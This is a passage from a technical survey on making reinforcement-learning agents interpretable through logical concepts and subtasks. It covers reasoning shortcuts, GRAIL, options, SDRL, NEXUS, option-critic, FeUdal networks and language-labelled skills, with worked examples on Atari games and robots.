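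Real driving scenes are harder still. On a dataset with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels didn't help with left turns, because many of the labels for the relevant concepts were wrong.

A shortcut does no harm while the system is used only for the task it was trained on, but it becomes dangerous when people reuse its concepts elsewhere. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the network reports pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so even training data with every combination of lights and pedestrians wouldn't expose the mistake. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that if the same network were used in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency,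 the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road. Formal verification wouldn't help, because a proof about `pedestrian` applies to whatever the network has attached to that name.

### Teaching an agent what "left of" means

An agent's rules can have the same problem. GRAIL, by Shindo and colleagues, combines logical rules with a neural policy, as BlendRL does, but learns what relations such as `left_of` mean in each game instead of having an expert define them.

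In GRAIL, a small neural network computes how true each relation is. Its only inputs are the horizontal and vertical gaps between the two objects, divided by the width $W$ and height $H$ of the screen:

$$v\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{W},\; \frac{y_1 - y_2}{H}\right) \in [0, 1]$$

The vertical gap lets the network learn that "left of a ladder" in *Kangaroo* should apply only on the ladder's own floor, but reward alone doesn't ensure that it learns this. If `left_of` appears in a rule for going right, training favours any function that is true when going right is rewarded. Shindo and colleagues warn that an agent could even confuse left and right.

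They therefore ask a language model to write a short Python function for each relation, such as a general version of "left". During training, GRAIL compares the learned function $v$ with the language model's function $\hat v$ at 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations of gaps. At each point, the disagreement is

$$-\big[\hat v \log v + (1 - \hat v)\log(1 - v)\big]$$

If the language model's function gives 0.9 and the learned one also gives 0.9, this is 0.33. If the learned one gives 0.1, as it might after swapping left and right, it is 2.08. The average over all points and relations is the *alignment loss* $L_{\text{CA}}$, which GRAIL adds to the usual training loss with the weight

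$$c\left(1 - \gamma\, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the last one. With $c = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. So the language model's function guides the agent early on, and the game's reward shapes the details later.

Training has two stages because the agent can't evaluate a rule until it has learned the relations in it, and it learns those relations only through the rules. The first stage removes the enemies, switches off the neural policy, fixes the rule weights and rewards only the main goals. The agent learns the relations over 10 million steps. The second stage freezes the relations, brings back the enemies, and trains the neural policy and the blending for 60 million steps.

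These are the average returns in the simplified games, from three training runs each:

| How the agent got its relations | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| No relations (neural agent) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Written by an expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o, used unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude, used unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
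| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In *Kangaroo*, the agent needed both the language model's guidance and its own experience. In *Seaquest*, where `left_of` ignores depth, reward alone did about as well. In *Skiing*, GRAIL improved on Claude's unchanged functions (−5,021 against −5,388) but did slightly worse than GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171).

### Good scores and inaccurate names

A high return doesn't show that the relations are correct. In *Kangaroo*, performance improved as the learned functions moved away from the language model's, so agreement with the language model's functions isn't a good test either. In *Skiing*, `left_of_flag` came to mean roughly "to the left of the flag and still above it on the slope". That meaning is useful for steering, but someone who reads the rule without seeing a map of the function would misunderstand it.

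Some of the learned relations were wrong. In several *Kangaroo* runs, `left_of_ladder` was also true near an unrelated ladder on another floor. `on_ladder` tended to be true on the top floor even when measured from a lower ladder, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues say that such errors typically appear when the alignment weight is too low.

The full games also showed a trade-off between return and the goals people care about. In *Kangaroo*, GRAIL with Claude earned the highest return, 8,155, but reached the top only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with expert definitions. In *Seaquest*, BlendRL earned the highest return, 4,706, but never completed the task of rescuing six divers, which GRAIL with GPT-4o completed 1.05 times per episode. The relations stayed frozen during this stage, so an agent can learn to collect small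 rewards instead of pursuing the goal even when its vocabulary stays the same.

GRAIL automates only part of the work. The list of relations and the rules come from outside the agent. A language model writes the rules, and OCAtari supplies the objects. A badly wrong function from the language model could still misdirect early training.

### Tests an inspector can run

The most direct test is a *labelled probe*, which compares a concept's values with human labels for a sample of images. A table of true against predicted concepts shows which concepts have been swapped or merged. A few images per concept may be enough for this, but rare errors take more images to find. If a concept is wrong in 5% of cases, an inspector needs 59 randomly chosen examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The sample should include situations that are rare in play, such as a kangaroo standing to the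 left of a ladder but one floor below it.

To probe for leakage, the inspector trains a small classifier to predict one concept from the value of another. If the concepts are independent, the classifier should do no better than chance. In the three-number experiment, each of the two named signs predicted the missing third with a ranking score of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5. When the concepts are related, as oxygen and time are in *Seaquest*, the inspector has to subtract how well the true values already predict each other.

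*Interventions* can change either the concept or the scene. Setting `red_light` to false shows whether the decision depends on that value. Finding out what the value means requires changing the scene, for example by removing the pedestrian from an image that contains no red light. If `red_light` then changes from true to false, the name is wrong. Games make such tests easy. For example, one version of *Seaquest* keeps the oxygen bar full at all times.

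Testing on *held-out combinations* requires no concept labels. A network that has swapped 4 and 5 gets 4 + 5 right but computes 4 + 2 as 7, so testing it on 4 + 2, a pair missing from training, exposes the swap. This test can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights under the original traffic rule, because both always mean "stop". The inspector needs a new rule that treats them differently, such as the ambulance's rule, and should try it in a simulator first.

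## How does splitting decisions into subtasks make an agent easier to read?

A policy that uses symbols to choose each joystick move can be too long to read, even when every symbol's name matches its meaning. NUDGE's logical policy for *Seaquest* has 16 rules, including four for lining up a shot and four for dodging. A hierarchy can use fewer rules because they only choose a subtask, such as surfacing for air, while a separate policy controls the joystick.

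### Actions that last many steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option can start in any state in a set $I$, follows a policy $\pi$, and stops on arrival in state $s$ with probability $\beta(s)$. In their example, `open-the-door` can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose among actions and longer options with the same methods.

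A meta-policy picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and then picks the next one. Here is an invented stretch of *Seaquest*:

| Steps | Option | Why it could start | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | `get_diver` | A diver is visible | The diver is on board |
| 41–65 | `fight_enemies` | A shark is close | The shark is destroyed |
| 66–120 | `get_diver` | Another diver is visible | The diver is on board |
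| 121–150 | `get_air` | Oxygen is below 0.2 | The tank is full |

The agent made 150 joystick moves but chose a subtask only four times. A person can follow the reason for each of those four choices, but the log contains no explanation for any of the joystick moves.

The joystick move now depends on both the screen and the option that is running. With oxygen at 0.15, the submarine keeps diving if it is still finishing `get_diver`, but climbs if it has already started `get_air`. A reader therefore needs to know which option is running. When an option ends, the agent picks the next one based only on the present state. A process like this, whose decisions last for varying numbers of steps, is called a *semi-Markov decision process*.

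An option has a Q-value, just as a single move does. If the option takes $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$, this value is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') \,\big]$$

where $o'$ ranges over the options that can start in $s'$. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that surfacing takes 30 steps, earns nothing on the way, and leads to a state worth 100. Its value is 0.99³⁰ × 100, or about 74.0. Fighting takes 10 steps, earns 20 points on the last one, and leaves the submarine short of air in a state worth 60. Its value is 0.99⁹ × 20 + 0.99¹⁰ × 60, or about 72.5, so the agent surfaces. If surfacing took 35 steps, its value would drop to 70.3 and the agent would fight first.

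An agent that always lets an option finish could run out of air on the way to a diver. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can improve on its original plan by interrupting options.

The log above is readable because a person chose the subtasks. This mathematics works whether or not an option has a name, so subtasks that a system discovers for itself may not be readable.

### Subtasks with names but no definitions

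A person can name a subtask without defining it. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, give the agent only a list of subtask names for each task, which they call a *policy sketch*. One of their test environments is a crafting game inspired by *Minecraft*. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives these two sketches as examples:

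```
make planks:  get wood, use workbench
make sticks:  get wood, use toolshed
```

Nobody tells the agent what wood looks like or when it has enough. Each name has its own neural network, shared by every task whose sketch contains that name. At each step, the network either makes a move or outputs a STOP action, which passes control to the next name in the sketch.

The agent earns a reward only for completing the whole task. After each batch of episodes, training adjusts the parameters $\theta_b$ of the network $\pi_b$ for each name $b$:

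$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \alpha \sum_i \big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed step $i$, $c_\tau(s_i)$ is a learned estimate of the discounted reward that usually follows from that state in task $\tau$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the estimate was 0.5 and a move leads to a discounted reward of 0.8, training makes that move more likely. Each task has its own estimate because the same step towards a tree can lead to different rewards in different tasks.

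Training starts with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones as the agent improves. This order matters because an agent that starts with random moves almost never finds the reward on tasks with four or five subtasks. Andreas and colleagues report that sketches led to better performance than methods that discover subtasks without guidance, and that the agent built up a library of interpretable behaviours.

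However, as with reasoning shortcuts, a correct final result doesn't guarantee that each name in a sketch has its intended meaning. The `get wood` network could stop one step short of the tree and leave each of the other two networks to take the last step. The agent would still make planks and sticks, so the reward would be the same. A task whose whole sketch was `get wood` would rule this out.

### A planner above, networks below

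Other researchers define the subtasks in logic and have a planning program put them in order. PEORL (2018) combined a planner with reinforcement learning in small worlds where the agent could store its values in a table. The same four researchers extended the idea to pixels in *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). SDRL needs a person to write down the objects, their properties and roughly how each subtask changes them, and a perception module to check whether a symbolic statement is true of an image.

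SDRL repeats a loop with three parts:

1. The *planner* searches for a sequence of subtasks with a higher total value than the previous plan. It starts by assuming that untried subtasks are extremely valuable, so it tries them.
2. The *controller* trains a neural network for each subtask in the plan. If a subtask leads from "at the ladder, without the key" to "at the key", it can start in any image that matches the first description and stops in any image that matches the second. The network earns a bonus for getting there.
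3. The *meta-controller* checks how often each network succeeded over the last 100 episodes. A success rate below 90% earns the subtask a large penalty. Otherwise, the subtask's reward comes from the environment. The meta-controller uses these rewards to update the subtask values, and the planner searches again.

The value of a plan $\Pi$ is the sum of the values $\rho$ of its steps:

$$\text{quality}(\Pi) = \sum_{(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) \in \Pi} \rho(s_i, a_i)$$

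The loop ends when the planner can't find a better plan. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the values have settled, the final plan is optimal among those the given symbols can express.

SDRL's only fixed goal is to find a more valuable plan. This helped in a version of Taxi that had a coupon worth 10 points and a reward for delivering the passenger that fell from 50 in steps of 5. Once that reward reached 15, the best plan was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger. SDRL switched to that plan, but PEORL did not, because its goal was to deliver the passenger.

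The main test was the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down to a key for 100 points, then carry it back up to a door for 300. Even a perfect run takes more than 200 joystick moves, and the pixel-based algorithm DQN often scores 0. The researchers named six locations, which gave 13 possible subtasks, and wrote their own code to recognise the locations in the image.

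SDRL found a plan for getting the key after about 500,000 steps and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. A hierarchical version of DQN still couldn't do so reliably after 2.5 million. The final plan has seven subtasks:

```
middle platform -> lower right ladder -> lower left ladder -> key
key -> lower left ladder -> lower right ladder -> middle platform -> right door
```

Each of the seven subtasks succeeded every time. Among the other six, the networks never learned to go straight from the lower right ladder to the key. In this experiment, an unreliable subtask carried a penalty of 100 and a reliable one a penalty of 10, so the two-step route through the lower left ladder had a lower total penalty. A network did learn to go to the right door without the key, but the planner dropped that subtask because it didn't contribute to the best plan. An engineer can work all this out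 from the subtasks' names and success rates.

It is harder to tell what SDRL's faster learning shows, since part of it presumably comes from knowledge that people wrote down. Lyu and colleagues treat interpretability as qualitative and did not measure it. The approach has remained uncommon. Saulières's survey of work up to 2024 lists only three interpretability-focused systems, including SDRL, that pair a planner with learned subtasks in this way.

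### Learning what each subtask requires

SDRL's planner must be given rules in advance for which subtasks are possible and what they change. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, have the agent learn these rules instead. In one of their environments, a robot moves through 16 rooms, some behind coloured locks. It observes only the room it is in and has no map of which rooms are connected.

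The robot starts with the most general rule possible, which is that it reaches any room it tries to reach:

```
reach(Y) :- try(X, Y)
```

When it tries to go from room 1 to room 2 and fails because there is a wall, this rule is clearly too broad. The learning program replaces it with narrower versions, each of which adds a condition or changes a variable. Later the robot may pass through a red lock with a red key. If no rule predicts that success, the program goes back to the general rule and narrows it in a different way. Gradients adjust the weights of the candidates, as in other differentiable logic. In simplified notation, the robot learned these rules, among others:

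```
reach(Y)   :- try(X, Y), connected(X, Y)
reach(Y)   :- try(X, Y), locked(X, Y, C), has_key(C)
has_key(C) :- reach(X), key_in(X, C)
```

A person can read the rules as a short guide to the building, though they leave out that the robot can carry only one key at a time. In the second environment, a robot had to visit coloured circles. The rules showed two restrictions that nobody had told it about, which were that it couldn't visit yellow before red or black before grey.

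The meta-policy then practises partly in the real environment and partly on predictions from the rules. In the rooms, Xu and Fekri report about 40% better sample efficiency than an ordinary hierarchical agent and 30% better than SDRL. They removed SDRL's transition rules for this test, so the result shows that learned rules are better than none, but not how they compare with hand-written ones. The rules also sped up learning on larger maps. But people and the simulator supplied the predicates and whether each was true at a given moment, so the robot learned how `locked` affects its movements without having to recognise a lock.

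### Three ways to choose a skill

NEXUS, a system by Emunds and colleagues, uses a few rules instead of a planner to choose a subtask, or *skill*, based on a list of objects. Its *Seaquest* agent has three skills: `surface`, `fight_enemies` and `rescue_divers`. Each skill has its own small neural network and its own reward. `rescue_divers` is rewarded when the count of divers on board rises, and `surface` when oxygen refills. `fight_enemies` gets 1 when the score rises and −1 when the submarine loses a life.

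All the skills learn from every step, whichever one is in control. If the submarine picks up a diver while fighting, that step also teaches `rescue_divers` how to pick up divers. For skill $n$, training moves the estimate $Q_n$ towards the target

$$R_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma\big[\lambda R_{n,t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q_n(s_{t+1}, a')\big]$$

Here $r_{n,t}$ is the reward for that skill alone, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to the rewards that followed rather than to the network's own estimate.

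Emunds and colleagues compare three meta-policies. The *neural* one learns from the game's reward which skill is worth most at each moment. It shows which skill is active but not why. The *symbolic* one is a fixed set of rules:

```
if oxygen_low or all_divers_collected:  surface
elif enemy_close:                       fight_enemies
elif diver_available:                   rescue_divers
else:                                   fight_enemies
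```

`oxygen_low` means below 10 on the game's scale, and `enemy_close` means within 40 pixels. A reader can trace every choice of skill to exactly one line.

In the *mixed* version, the rules only determine which skills are allowed. Fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. A neural network then picks the allowed skill with the highest estimated value. So if oxygen is low and a shark is close, the rules don't determine whether the submarine will surface or fight.

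The network makes a large share of the decisions. The mixed agent used its diver skill in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps where that skill was allowed, so the skill was allowed in about two thirds of all steps. Fighting was always allowed, so the network had a choice of skills in at least two thirds of steps. When Emunds and colleagues replaced its choices with random ones among the allowed skills, performance dropped notably.

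All three versions choose a skill again at every step instead of letting one run to its end. In the symbolic version, a reader needs only the current state to know which skill is active. But a threshold can cut a skill short. A classic `get_air` option can run until the tank is full, while a rule that checks for low oxygen stops applying as soon as the level is back above 10.

### Counting rules and checks

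Emunds and colleagues compared their rules with NUDGE's, which choose joystick actions. They counted how many conditions a reader would have to check to reach a decision:

| Rules for *Seaquest* | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The symbolic version's four lines take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks to reach, an average of 3. For NUDGE, the rules count as a list read from top to bottom, so the first takes 1 check and the last takes 46. The averages weight every line equally, and although some lines come up far more often than others in real play, the symbolic version never needs more than 4 checks.

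But NUDGE's 16 rules choose a joystick action, while the NEXUS rules choose only a skill and leave the action to networks that the count doesn't include. By this count, the mixed version is also the simplest of the three, even though its rules often don't determine which skill the agent will use.

### More divers, but no clear lead

The next table shows average returns, followed by a measure of progress towards the goal in the game's manual. This is the number of divers collected in *Seaquest* and the percentage of the level completed in *Kangaroo*, where figures above 100% presumably mean that the agent went on to the next level. The simplified games have no enemies or other threats. PPO and PQN are ordinary agents without skills, trained on the same object lists.

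| Agent | *Seaquest* | *Seaquest*, simplified | *Kangaroo* | *Kangaroo*, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915; 6.7 | 0; 4.7 | 550; 33% | 150; 33% |
| PQN | 1,361; 4.8 | 0; 4.0 | 950; 47% | 339; 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101; 9.2 | 0; 6.7 | 1,889; 71% | 551; 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229; 12.4 | 9,417; 41.0 | 1,030; 84% | 449; 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186; 10.8 | 2,483; 15.3 | 909; 86% | 675; 72% |
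| NUDGE | 47; 4.1 | 113; 7.3 | 1,522; 110% | 1,967; 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139; 15.8 | 24,756; 55.6 | 1,956; 102% | 1,944; 118% |

In *Seaquest*, the three versions of NEXUS earned similar returns, and all beat the ordinary agents. The rules made a large difference once the enemies were gone. Without enemies, `enemy_close` is never true, so the symbolic agent goes after divers whenever it can. The neural meta-policy had learned to choose skills with enemies around, and its return fell to 0. In *Kangaroo*, the rules helped the agent climb further in the ordinary game, but the symbolic agent did worse once the threats were gone.

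Results varied a lot between training runs. The neural version's return of 1,889 in *Kangaroo* has a standard deviation of 1,771, so its lead over the other two versions may be chance. BlendRL made more progress than NEXUS in both games, and NUDGE made more progress than NEXUS in *Kangaroo*. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of these agents' success in the simplified games to detailed hand-written logic, such as exactly when to fire. NEXUS needs much less hand-written logic because its networks learn those details, but this makes the details unreadable.

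The separate skill networks seem to matter as well as the extra rewards. The researchers trained three ordinary PQN agents with the same skill rewards, applied in a different way for each agent. For one of them, the symbolic rules chose which reward counted at each step. All three fell well short of NEXUS. They learned individual skills, such as surfacing, but couldn't coordinate them.

### Where the rules and objects came from

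The language model GPT-4o drafted the skills, most of the rewards and the symbolic rules from each game's description. The researchers then made substantial changes. For *Seaquest*, they dropped one of the four skills, avoiding obstacles, and changed the rewards for the other three. They also set the thresholds and reordered the rules so that surfacing comes first instead of escaping from nearby threats. They wrote the skill rewards for a third game, *Crafter*, themselves and derived the mixed rules by hand. An expert therefore still has to understand the game well enough to correct the draft.

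The simulator supplied exact object positions. To imitate a real detector, the researchers removed 10% of object detections and added errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. When agents trained without these errors were tested with them in *Seaquest*, all performed significantly worse, although the versions with rules still rescued a fairly high number of divers. When the errors were also present in training, the NEXUS agents' performance dropped only slightly.

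### Why did the submarine sink?

Emunds and colleagues claim to show why the agent chose a skill and what that skill was trained to achieve, but not how the network carries it out. They left a study with human readers for future work.

Suppose the submarine hits a shark on its way up. The symbolic rules show that it was surfacing because oxygen had dropped below 10. An engineer who thinks this was too late can raise that number and run the game again.

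The engineer can next check the reward for `surface`, which contains no penalty for losing a life. The researchers had moved that penalty into `fight_enemies` when they dropped the skill for avoiding obstacles. Training may therefore have done little to teach the surfacing network to avoid sharks. The engineer can test this by adding a penalty and retraining.

A skill's reward can also show that its name is too narrow. `fight_enemies` earns a reward whenever the score rises, and in *Seaquest* the score also rises when the submarine delivers divers, so the network could have learned to deliver some divers too.

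The rules and rewards don't show whether the surfacing network detected the shark. To find out, the engineer would have to examine the network itself or run it with the shark in different positions.

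## Do subtasks stay readable when the system chooses them itself?

The engineer who asked why the submarine sank could start from the skill's name and reward because people had written both. Writing them for every new game takes work, so many researchers let the system choose its own subtasks. Some systems learn subtasks as numbered options or vectors, which a person then has to interpret. Others, mostly robots, write each subtask as a sentence that anyone can read, but the robot may not do what the sentence describes.

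### Learning options from the score alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn options without naming any subtasks. A person chooses only the number of options. Training then adjusts each option's policy and stopping condition, along with the meta-policy, to increase the return.

Suppose option $\omega$ is running when the agent arrives in state $s$. Let $Q(s,\omega)$ be the expected return if the option continues, $V(s)$ the expected return if the meta-policy chooses again, and $\beta$ the probability that the option stops. The value of arriving in $s$ is

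$$U = (1-\beta)\,Q(s,\omega) + \beta\,V(s)$$

In a made-up example, continuing is worth 72 and choosing again is worth 74. With $\beta$ at 0.5, $U$ is 73. Raising $\beta$ to 0.6 increases $U$ to 73.2, so training makes the option more likely to stop there.

If the meta-policy always picks the best option, $V(s)$ is the highest value that any option has in that state, so continuing the current option can never be worth more. Training can therefore push an option to stop sooner, but never to last longer. Bacon and colleagues found that their options became shorter during training. They had expected this because an agent can play any such game optimally with single actions.

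The return also can't distinguish a sensible division of the work from a useless one. Take the 150 moves of *Seaquest* from the previous section, and imagine three agents that make exactly the same joystick moves:

| How the agent divides the work | Switches between options | Return |
|---|---|---|
| One option plays the whole game | 0 | Same |
| Separate options for divers, enemies and air | 3 | Same |
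| 18 options, each of which always makes one joystick move | Up to 149 | Same |

Only the middle agent is worth reading, but training to maximize return does not favor it. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) reports that options learned this way tend to collapse, either into a single option that does everything or into a new choice at every step. Even the middle agent's options are numbered arbitrarily, since swapping options 1 and 2 throughout changes nothing in the game.

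To counter the shrinking in their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added a small margin to training, which treated an option as worth continuing if its value was within 0.01 of what a new choice would bring. When they used only two options in *Seaquest*, they found the result easy to interpret because one option moved the submarine up and the other moved it down. But knowing that an option moves the submarine up doesn't explain why, since it may go up to get air, dodge a shark or line up a shot. They make no similar claim about their main Atari agents, which had eight options each.

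In a grid of four rooms, the learned options tended to stop near the doorways, which a person might also choose as subgoals. Training to maximise return can produce readable subtasks when the layout of the task favours them, but this objective doesn't require subtasks to be readable.

### What switching costs and diversity terms change

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, charge the agent a cost $\eta$ whenever it ends an option. Their reasoning is that choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap. They also expect longer options to be easier to interpret. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average cost per step is

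$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\kappa$ at 0.9, this is about $0.11\,\eta$. An option that always stops after one step incurs the full $\eta$, about nine times as much. During training, the cost acts as a margin that the gain from choosing again must exceed before the option becomes more likely to stop. If continuing is worth 72, choosing again is worth 74, and $\eta$ is 3, the option becomes less likely to stop because the gain of 2 is smaller than $\eta$.

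In the table above, this switching penalty counts heavily against the agent with 18 one-move options. But the agent with a single option incurs none, so it now ranks above the readable one. The penalty can therefore prevent collapse into one-move options while encouraging collapse into a single option. Its size also has to suit the game, since a penalty of 3 matters when options are worth about 70 but hardly matters when they are worth 7,000.

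Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, try to avoid this tuning by making the cost depend on the situation. Their target for the cost is the current option's lead over its best rival:

$$C(s,\omega) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,\omega) - \max_{\omega' \neq \omega} Q(s,\omega')\Big\}$$

If surfacing is worth 74 and the next best option is worth 60, the penalty for leaving `surface` is 14. The penalty drops to zero once another option is worth at least as much. The agent can't learn this penalty by maximising its return, because the return after penalties is highest when the penalty is zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the penalty separately to match the gap in value.

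They tested the method in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. After the target moved, their agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. This is evidence that the agent abandons an outdated option sooner, but it doesn't show whether a person could recognise what the option was for.

A different remedy is to reward options for being distinguishable. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network to guess from the current state which skill is running. If $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to the correct skill $z$, and $p(z)$ is how often that skill runs, the reward is

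$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With eight equally common skills, the reward is 0 for a guess no better than chance and log 8, or about 2.08, for a certain, correct guess. Eight copies of the same behaviour would earn nothing. But eight skills that each kept the submarine in a different part of the screen would earn almost the full reward, even if none of them rescued a diver or refilled the tank. A skill can therefore be distinct, and so easier to recognise, without being a subtask that anyone would have a name for.

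### Goals as directions

Vezhnevets and colleagues give the lower level a reason to do what the upper level specifies. They build on *feudal reinforcement learning*, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993. An upper network, called the Manager, turns the screen into a state vector $s_t$ and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of those vectors. A lower network, the Worker, chooses the joystick moves and earns a bonus if the state changes in the direction of recent goals:

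$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the change points in the same direction as the goal, 0 if it is at a right angle to the goal, and −1 if it points the opposite way. For example, if the goal is (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6. In the experiments, $c$ was 10, so each goal covered the next ten steps.

No gradient passes from the Worker to the Manager. The researchers point out that if both networks were trained together on the return, the goals would lose their meaning and become ordinary internal values. The Manager instead learns to output the directions of change that led to higher returns than expected, so each goal is defined as a direction in which it is useful for the state to move.

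However, that definition refers to a space that the Manager learned, and nobody has named its dimensions, so the researchers had to interpret the goals after training. For *Seaquest*, they recorded some goals from play, gave the Worker a single goal for each episode, and mapped where the submarine went. One goal sent it up for air, and others kept it in particular areas. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, they searched for the later frame that best matched each goal. Many matches fell at a few useful places, two of which were roughly the ladder and the key that people had chosen by hand in earlier work.

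These maps are good evidence that some goals correspond to recognisable behaviour. They are less useful for explaining a particular move in an ordinary game, where the Worker receives a sum of recent goals instead of one constant goal. The Worker also receives the game's reward, so it may chase a nearby shark that is worth points even when the goal directs it towards the surface. The researchers tried removing the game's reward from the Worker, which would have tied it more closely to its goals, but that version performed worse.

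### Option vectors that group similar behaviour

Much of the later research is about how to learn options rather than how a person could name them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists extensions of option-critic that make policies safer, add more levels of hierarchy and learn when an option can start.

Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the question of meaning. Their system learns from recordings of simulated robots. It cuts them into segments of fixed length, so options can't shrink during training. An encoder turns the first and last state of each segment into a vector, which is the option. Two value networks shape the encoder:

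- The lower-level network has to predict which actions lead to the segment's last state, so it needs different vectors for options that call for different actions.
- The upper-level network only has to predict how useful an option is for the final goal, so it encourages options with the same effect to share a vector.

For a four-legged robot in a maze, "go two metres down" could then be the same option in every corridor. To check this, the researchers grouped segments with similar behaviour and compared their vectors. Vectors from the same group were close together and far from those of other groups, so a person could probably name regions of the space. Each alternative method the researchers tried either spread similar behaviours out or made different ones overlap.

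Another of their tests shows why those names would be incomplete. The system normally chooses a new option at every step. When the researchers made it hold each option for 13 steps, its success rate fell from 70% to 14% on a task with two cubes, and from 68% to 54% in a maze. Wibault and colleagues suggest that, in the cube task, the option contains a lot of information about the next action. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, because a vector that someone labels "move the cube left" would also steer the arm's next small movement.

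### Names from a language model

Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to label options that the agent has discovered. One of their environments is Office World, a grid in which the agent delivers coffee and mail. People supply four propositions, which are whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. The system then works as follows:

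1. The agent moves at random until one of the propositions changes.
2. The system stores the situations before and after the change as a new option, and trains a policy to bring about the same change.
3. A language model receives both situations and returns a label. If the agent had coffee before and has delivered it afterwards, the label is `act(coffee, office)`.
4. If the policy succeeds often enough, the system saves it under that label and reuses it when the same label comes up again.

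The label is fairly trustworthy because it describes a change that the system can check. But the language model chooses among only nine labels, because its instructions allow three starting points and three end points. The agent also can't discover an option whose effect isn't among the propositions. People still supplied the vocabulary, as they did for the concept bottlenecks, and the system found which changes were possible and how to make them.

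The label also leaves out how the agent gets from start to end. A route through the office plants would have the same label as a route around them, so the system needs a separate way to enforce instructions such as "avoid the plants". In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the language model gave the same label, `act(RightLadder, MiddleLadder)`, to an option with the key and one without it. That let the agent reuse one policy for both, which makes sense there. If carrying the key changed which route was safe, the shared label would hide that difference.

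During training, language can also shape what a subtask means. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a person describes how the agent should behave, and a language model turns the description into two rewards for a given set of subtasks. One reward, $r_H(o^-, s, o)$, scores the choice of subtask $o$ after the previous subtask $o^-$. The other, $r_L(s, o, a)$, scores an action $a$ while subtask $o$ is running.

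In *Seaquest*, "rescue a diver before you fight" would go into the first reward, and "stay away from sharks while surfacing" into the second. An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action, so it can't penalise a move during surfacing and allow the same move in the same state during a fight. Qian and colleagues prove that the pair of rewards can express more preferences than one ordinary reward. The pair encourages the agent to make a subtask match its description, provided the language model wrote the rewards correctly.

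### Robots that write down their next step

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Several systems add a written subtask between the instruction and the movements, so a person can read what the robot is supposed to do next.

RT-H (Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) uses very short steps. Given an image and a task such as opening a jar, the network first produces a phrase like "move arm forward". It then runs again with that phrase as an extra input and outputs the movement. A program derived the training phrases from recorded arm movements, so nobody had to write them.

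A person can replace a phrase while the robot is working. On eight tabletop tasks, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time by itself, compared with 25% for RT-2, an earlier model that goes straight from the task to the movement. When a person corrected its phrases, RT-H succeeded nearly every time. After further training on 30 corrected episodes per task, it reached 63% without help. RT-2 fell to 13% after training on episodes in which a person had taken control of the arm.

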